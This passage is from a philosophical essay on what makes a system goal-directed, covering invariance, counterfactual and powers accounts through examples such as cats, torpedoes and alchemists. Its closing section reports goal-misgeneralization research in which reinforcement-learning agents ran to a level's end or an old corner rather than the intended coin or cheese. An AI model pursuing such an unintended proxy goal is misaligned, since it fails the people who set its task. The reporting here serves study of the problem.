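More ways of behaving would have reached a larger region, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. With larger regions, the search found goals that scored higher than the true one, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and "reach those squares" predicted its path more exactly than "reach the region". With a single square, the search scored slightly below the true goal, since it isn't certain to find the best candidate.

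This version has an advantage over *P* and *Q* because nobody has to name the goal. But someone still has to list the variables the goal might concern. If the list includes the system's own actions, every predictable system gets the highest possible score, because we can always suppose that its goal is to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions off the list, so under their measure, too, goals concern outcomes.

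Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to affect it. They describe a mouse in a maze without any cheese, a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it turns. In each case, random behaviour does as well as any other, so an observer can't distinguish it from pursuit of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, and they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not proof that there is none. That is a reasonable answer for the stone, because its behaviour can't tell us whether it has a goal.

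MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't help with the marble. If we treat the marble's direction at each moment as a choice between left and right, it gets the highest possible score, because assuming that it wants to be at the bottom predicts every move on its way down. But the measure compares this prediction only with chance. The law of gravity predicts the moves just as well, so a stricter test would check whether assuming a goal improves on the best physical prediction. MacDermott and colleagues mention related work by Laurent Orseau and others, which estimates from a system's behaviour whether it is an agent or "just a device".

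Attributing a goal to the marble adds nothing, but the same is true of a thermostat once we have the circuit diagram and know how the room loses heat. Braithwaite had made this point about the torpedo. On this test, the degree to which something has a goal would depend on how much physics the observer knew, which Babcock wanted to avoid.

Researchers have begun to apply such measures to language models, where it matters whether a model failed at a task because it couldn't do it or because it wasn't directed at it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The method estimates a model's abilities in controlled settings, works out the best that a system with those abilities could do on the whole task, and compares this with what the model does. Rajcic and Søgaard think that, in theory, this could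 also deal with the stone, since the method would account for its inability to move. But it isn't obvious what score the stone should get, because staying where it is would be both the best and the worst it could do.

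## Goals that are missed, impossible or hard to tell apart

People, animals and machines can pursue goals they never reach. A torpedo follows a decoy and misses the ship. A salmon swims towards the stream where it hatched, although the stream has dried up. Alchemists spent their lives looking for the philosopher's stone, a substance that they hoped would turn base metals into gold but that never existed. If a goal is the outcome that stays the same across a range of conditions, it is hard to say what these goals are, because the outcomes don't occur.

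Tugby reports that the philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories. The torpedo is an easy case for these theories because other torpedoes of the same design have hit ships, so an observer can infer what this one was heading for. An observer can't infer an alchemist's goal in the same way, because nobody has ever seen an alchemist succeed.

### Searches without an object

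In 1959 Israel Scheffler used searches for things that don't exist to object to defining goals by negative feedback. As Lee and McShea summarise the objection, people can look for the philosopher's stone or the Holy Grail even though neither could ever send a signal to correct their course. Taylor had made a similar point with keys left on a train, but a search of the train would have found the keys, whereas no search would have found the stone. Tugby adds that plasticity fails along with feedback, since there can't be several routes to something that doesn't exist.

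A definition could stop requiring that the goal be reached. Scheffler considered this concession on Braithwaite's behalf in 1963 and thought it led to another problem, which he called the difficulty of multiple goals. A cat might crouch in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If the cat doesn't have to catch anything, its crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse, but also with waiting for a bird or a bowl of cream.

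Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who sometimes cried at night while both parents slept through it. He might have been crying for milk, for play or for a cuddle. If having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the behaviour fits all three goals equally well, then nothing makes one of them, rather than the others, the baby's goal. Tugby stresses that the difficulty is therefore not only about what an observer can know. A theorist could appeal to what the baby wants or represents, but the invariance theorists had hoped to explain goals without doing so.

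### What the cat would do

The natural repair is to define a goal by what the system would do in other conditions. In another of Scheffler's examples, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. The door never opens, but if it had, the dog would have gone out. Similarly, if a philosopher's stone had been within the alchemist's reach, he would have taken it. Sommerhoff's definition and Nagel's remarks about the blood already had this form, so the repair fits the theory.

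Scheffler's crouching cat is a problem for the repaired definition. The cat would catch a mouse if one came out, but it would also drink a bowl of cream if one appeared. The definition therefore gives the cat two goals, one of which it doesn't seem to have.

This objection works against asking what the cat would *take*, but we can also ask what would make it leave. To give the cream hypothesis a fair chance, suppose the cat's owner sometimes puts a bowl of cream beside the hole.

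| Change | A cat waiting for a mouse | A cat waiting for cream |
|---|---|---|
| The mice move out and their smell fades | Leaves | Stays |
| Someone boards up the hole | Leaves | Stays |
| The owner goes out for the evening | Stays | Leaves |

The comparison depends on which circumstances the cat's crouching is matched to, as in Sommerhoff's directive correlation. It doesn't require success, since the cat catches nothing and drinks nothing in any of these conditions. If the cat leaves when the smell fades, it was waiting for a mouse, even if it would gladly have accepted cream.

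The cat's goal is still somewhat ambiguous, because the cat would probably catch a vole if one came out, and the smell of voles would probably keep it there too. "Small prey" may therefore describe its goal better than "a mouse". An account based on behaviour gives no reason to prefer the narrower description, but it isn't obvious that the cat distinguishes mice from voles either.

### Live wires and fresh salmon

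Counterfactual definitions face further counterexamples, which Tugby shows closely match those in a separate debate about *dispositions*. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that a thing can have without ever displaying it. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks. According to the simplest analysis, a thing is disposed to do *M* when *S* happens if and only if it would do *M* if *S* happened. For example, a wire is live if and only if current would flow through a conductor that touched it.

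In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a machine, the "electro-fink", that cuts off the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, but no current would flow if anything touched it. Tugby constructs a similar case for the cat. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, the owner would at once offer the cat some salmon, which it much prefers, and the cat would forget the mouse.

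Nissen published similar examples in 1981, well before Martin. A man may have the goal of unlocking a door even though he would give up as soon as he saw how difficult the lock looked. Another may have the goal of lifting a heavy weight even though he would pull a muscle as soon as he tried. The same can be said of the trapped dog, which might feel bitter cold through the open door and decide to stay in the cave.

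David Lewis repaired the analysis of dispositions in 1997 by holding the thing's inner state fixed. The electro-fink changes the wire, so Lewis asked what would happen if the property that makes the wire live lasted long enough for current to flow. Applied to the cat, the definition becomes roughly that if a mouse appeared and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough, it would catch the mouse. The salmon is no longer a counterexample, because it works by changing those properties. The same is true of the forbidding lock, which changes the man's determination, and of the pulled muscle.

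The definition can't hold all of a system's properties fixed, because a persistent system succeeds partly by changing its inner state. If the mouse darts under a chair, the cat has to turn and follow. The definition should hold fixed only whatever keeps the cat chasing the mouse, but that description relies on the notion of a goal, which the definition was meant to explain. Tugby makes this complaint about the dog, for which the obvious proviso would be "and the dog's goal did not change". An engineer can avoid this circularity for a thermostat by specifying the position of its dial. Avoiding it for the cat would require a physiological description of its motives, which nobody can yet give.

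### The bird that only wounds

Lewis's repair deals with interference that changes the system, but not with interference from outside. Alexander Bird's example is a pile of uranium, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction once it exceeds a critical mass. Boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, without altering the uranium. Philosophers call such a factor an *antidote*. A *mimicker* produces the effect in something that lacks the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes such an irritating noise when struck that a man nearby tears it to pieces. The dish would break if someone struck it, so the simple analysis wrongly counts it as fragile.

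In 1984 Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses its target, so it generally wounds its prey instead of killing it. By assumption its goal is to kill, but what it does and would do suggest that its goal is to wound. Tugby develops the example in two ways. In one, the prey casts unusual shadows that disorient the bird, and these shadows are an antidote. In the other, the bird behaves in every encounter as if its goal were to wound, which is a case of mimicry.

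The shadows pose little problem for an invariance account. The bird would kill in even light, so a wider range of conditions reveals the goal. The other version is harder, but a strike is only part of a hunt. Russell's first mark of directed activity was that action stops once the goal is reached. If the bird returns to attack an animal it has already wounded, or stops hunting when someone gives it a carcass, wounding isn't its goal.

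Suppose instead that the bird flew off contentedly after every wound and ignored carcasses. Then only Ehring's assumption would favour killing as its goal. Someone who thinks that natural selection determines goals could still defend the assumption, because the bird's ancestors survived by eating what they killed. An invariance theorist could answer that killing is the function of the bird's attacks, and that in this unusual bird the goal differs from the function.

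The machine that overshoots a light in ever wider swings needs different treatment, because its own steering makes it miss. If its inner state is held fixed, it will keep missing. But its corrections change direction at the light, which identifies the light as its goal even if it never gets there. The test is now whether the machine would steer in the right direction, rather than whether it would succeed. This doesn't help with the alchemist, who can't tell which direction is right.

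### Obstacles and proportions

Woodfield, who was not an invariance theorist himself, suggested that Braithwaite might adopt another proviso, that the behaviour would have ended in the outcome if there had been no obstacles. The absence of something essential also counts as an obstacle, so the proviso covers many cases, including the shadows, the salmon, the cold and the fact that there is no philosopher's stone.

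Tugby objects that the proviso needs an account of what an obstacle is. A list won't work, because there may be endlessly many things that could come between a cat and a mouse. If an obstacle is defined as whatever prevents the outcome, the proviso means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of any outcome. A dog fast asleep in the cave would go outside unless something, such as being asleep, prevented it, so even this dog would have the goal of leaving. Requiring "ideal conditions" hides the same problem, because we would have to know the dog's goal to decide which conditions were ideal.

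The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants to exclude every obstacle. The basic definition of persistence doesn't need to, because it requires compensation only within *some* range. A cat that would catch the mouse whether it ran left, right or under a chair qualifies, regardless of how the cat would respond to a salmon. Tugby's definition of a disturbance sounds like the trivial definition of an obstacle, but it does no harm, because the system has to overcome disturbances, whereas Woodfield's proviso excuses it from overcoming obstacles.

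This leaves the question of how often a system has to succeed. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a thing has a disposition if it would display it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Tugby considers this one of the more promising ideas in the debate, but notes Barbara Vetter's argument that it, too, risks becoming trivial.

Requiring a fixed proportion of successes seems wrong for goals. A person who buys a lottery ticket is trying to win, even if only one ticket in ten million wins. A proportion also gives the wrong answer about Scheffler's cat, which would drink nearly every bowl of cream that appeared but might catch only a third of the mice. Counting the cases also raises Woodfield's worry about finer descriptions.

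Comparing success with a baseline works better, as it did in Lee and McShea's measure of persistence. Suppose that in 100 evenings a cat crouching by the hole catches a mouse on 30, while a cat sitting elsewhere catches one on 5. Cream turns up on 20 evenings wherever the cat sits. Crouching by the hole adds 25 mice and no cream. Buying a lottery ticket also passes this test, because it raises the chance of winning from zero to one in ten million. But the definition needs more than this comparison, because crouching also raises the cat's chance of getting stiff legs. Stiff legs don't count as a goal under the persistence criterion, because the cat does nothing to keep them stiff when something threatens to loosen them.

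### Goals as real powers

Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that every counterfactual definition will fail, but he thinks the difficulties are reason enough to consider what many philosophers did with dispositions from the 1990s onwards, when they accepted them as real and irreducible properties, or *powers*. On this view, a lump of salt has the power to dissolve even if it stays dry for ever, and its solubility explains why it would dissolve in water, rather than the other way round.

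Tugby proposes that a goal-directed system has a power whose exercise is plastic and persistent. A marble has the power to roll, but if someone pushes it off course, it doesn't return to its old path. Tugby counts every power as directed at an end, including those of an electron, but reserves the word "goal" for the ends of complex systems such as homing missiles.

On this view, goals can go unfulfilled because powers in general can exist without producing anything. The proposal also answers a question that the counterfactual theorists left open, namely what makes their counterfactuals true. If the dog would leave when the door opened, something must make that true, and Tugby suspects that it is the dog's goal. If so, the counterfactual can't also be what gives the dog its goal.

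That argument is stronger for the dog than for the torpedo. The torpedo's physical parts make its counterfactuals true, and none of those parts is a goal. Someone could say the same about the dog's nervous system, even though nobody can yet work out the dog's behaviour from it. Tugby is right that the counterfactuals need a basis in the system as it is now, but ordinary physical organisation could provide that basis without any irreducible directedness.

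Powers also don't settle which goal the cat has, because it has both the power to catch mice and the power to drink cream. Tugby discusses a doctor who could in some sense either heal or murder her patients. He answers that only the power to heal is at work in a benevolent doctor, who would have to change psychologically before she could exercise the other. He also distinguishes an active power from a latent one, like that of a missile in its holding bay. The cat's power to catch mice could therefore be active while its power to drink cream is latent. That sounds right, but to find out which power is active, we would have to board up the hole or send the owner out, as an invariance theorist would.

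Nick Kroll, whose theory of powers Tugby draws on, holds that a process directed at an end would reach that end if it continued without interruption. "Without interruption" is as hard to specify as "without obstacles", but this matters less to Kroll, who takes directedness as basic and isn't trying to define it. The overshooting machine is a harder case because it never reaches the light even though nothing interrupts it. Tugby allows that the interfering factor can be part of the system itself, so he could count the machine's faulty steering as an interruption. But we call the steering faulty because we already take the light to be the goal, which we learned from the machine's corrections.

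Other critics find it mysterious that a property of the salt could be directed at a dissolving that never happens. Tugby replies that solubility is directed at dissolving as a type of event, not at any particular instance. He follows Plato in holding that types exist even if they never have instances. On this view, the alchemist's search does have something to be directed at, but accepting the view means accepting a great many abstract objects that nobody can observe.

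Okasha, who favours inner representations, thinks the failures of hypothetical definitions are a reason to abandon the "behaviorist pretence" altogether.

### Impossible goals and false successes

Ehring also described a man called Smith who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. Nagel's definition requires a system to be able to reach its goal by adjusting its parts. No adjustment will let Smith exceed the speed of light, so by this definition he doesn't have that goal. The theory of powers has a similar problem, because it is strange to say that Smith has a power to do the impossible.

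Tugby considers two responses to this problem. He could limit his theory to systems that don't act on intentions and let Smith's intention determine Smith's goal, but then there would be two unrelated kinds of goal-directedness. Or he could say that travelling faster than light is one of Plato's types, even though the laws of physics rule out any instance of it. This would not help with people who tried to square the circle using only a ruler and compass. Their goal was mathematically impossible, and Tugby finds it difficult to see how there could be types for such goals.

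An experimenter may be able to identify an impossible goal by faking success. Suppose Smith's crew rig his instruments to show that the ship has passed the speed of light. If he cuts the engines and celebrates, passing it was his goal. If he keeps accelerating, he probably just wanted to go as fast as possible. An alchemist would presumably stop searching if someone gave him a convincing fake stone, and start again when he discovered the fraud.

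An invariance theorist can use these tests, since they still examine behaviour under changed conditions. But they work only because Smith and the alchemist have some standard of success that a fake can appear to meet. For goals that nothing could satisfy, the defenders of inner representation seem to be right that such a representation explains the behaviour, even if we learn of it by watching what people do.

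### Light, oxygen and a moving coin

Goals can also be hard to tell apart when a system reaches all of them together. In a 1973 paper, Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that follow the light up and down each day. He believed that the oxygen supply normally varies with the intensity of sunlight, so an observer at a lake would see the plankton keep both steady. An experimenter can separate the two by using a lamp to change the light without changing the oxygen. Wright concluded that the plankton's goal was constant light, and that the function of their movement was to keep the oxygen supply constant.

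Okasha points out that although light is the main cue for the movement, the benefit is more likely to be safety from predators than a steady supply of oxygen. Wright's method still works, because a lamp can change the light without changing either the predators or the oxygen.

Plankton might, however, use light as a cue for danger, in which case they would respond to the lamp in the same way. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the number of predators while keeping the light constant. If the plankton then moved to a different depth, avoiding predators would be at least part of their goal. If they only followed the light, only their evolutionary history would connect the movement with predators, and that history concerns the movement's function rather than its goal.

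Okasha also questions Wright's claim that a function can be a later consequence of the goal. If a behaviour produces *g*, and *g* produces some benefit *c*, then producing *g* is also beneficial and could equally be called the function. Choosing between them is partly a matter of convention, and Okasha thinks the same is probably true of choosing "the" goal. For goals, though, an experimenter can sometimes break the causal chain. For example, a rat presses a lever and gets a pellet that nourishes it. If someone substitutes pellets that taste the same but don't nourish, and the rat eventually gives up, it was not working for the taste alone. The choice of goal is conventional only where breaking the chain doesn't change what the system does.

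Computer scientists have found the same ambiguity in artificial agents. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall, they also tried a wall that it could pass through, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The agent did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, only slightly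 more than the 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. A different agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any reward, turned back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored agents on both the intended goal, such as reaching cheese, and the unintended one, such as reaching the corner where the cheese used to be. The scores suggest that agents that missed the cheese could still find their way to the corner.

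Langosco and colleagues compare this problem with a distinction that Amin and Singh drew in 2016 about inferring rewards from behaviour. Behaviour may fit two goals only because nobody has yet observed a situation in which they conflict, and an experimenter can create such a situation with a lamp or a moved coin. But doubling every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged in every situation, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish the doubled rewards from the originals. An invariance theorist can reasonably treat them as two descriptions of one goal. Someone who identifies goals with inner representations may have to count them as different goals, because a system could store either set of numbers.
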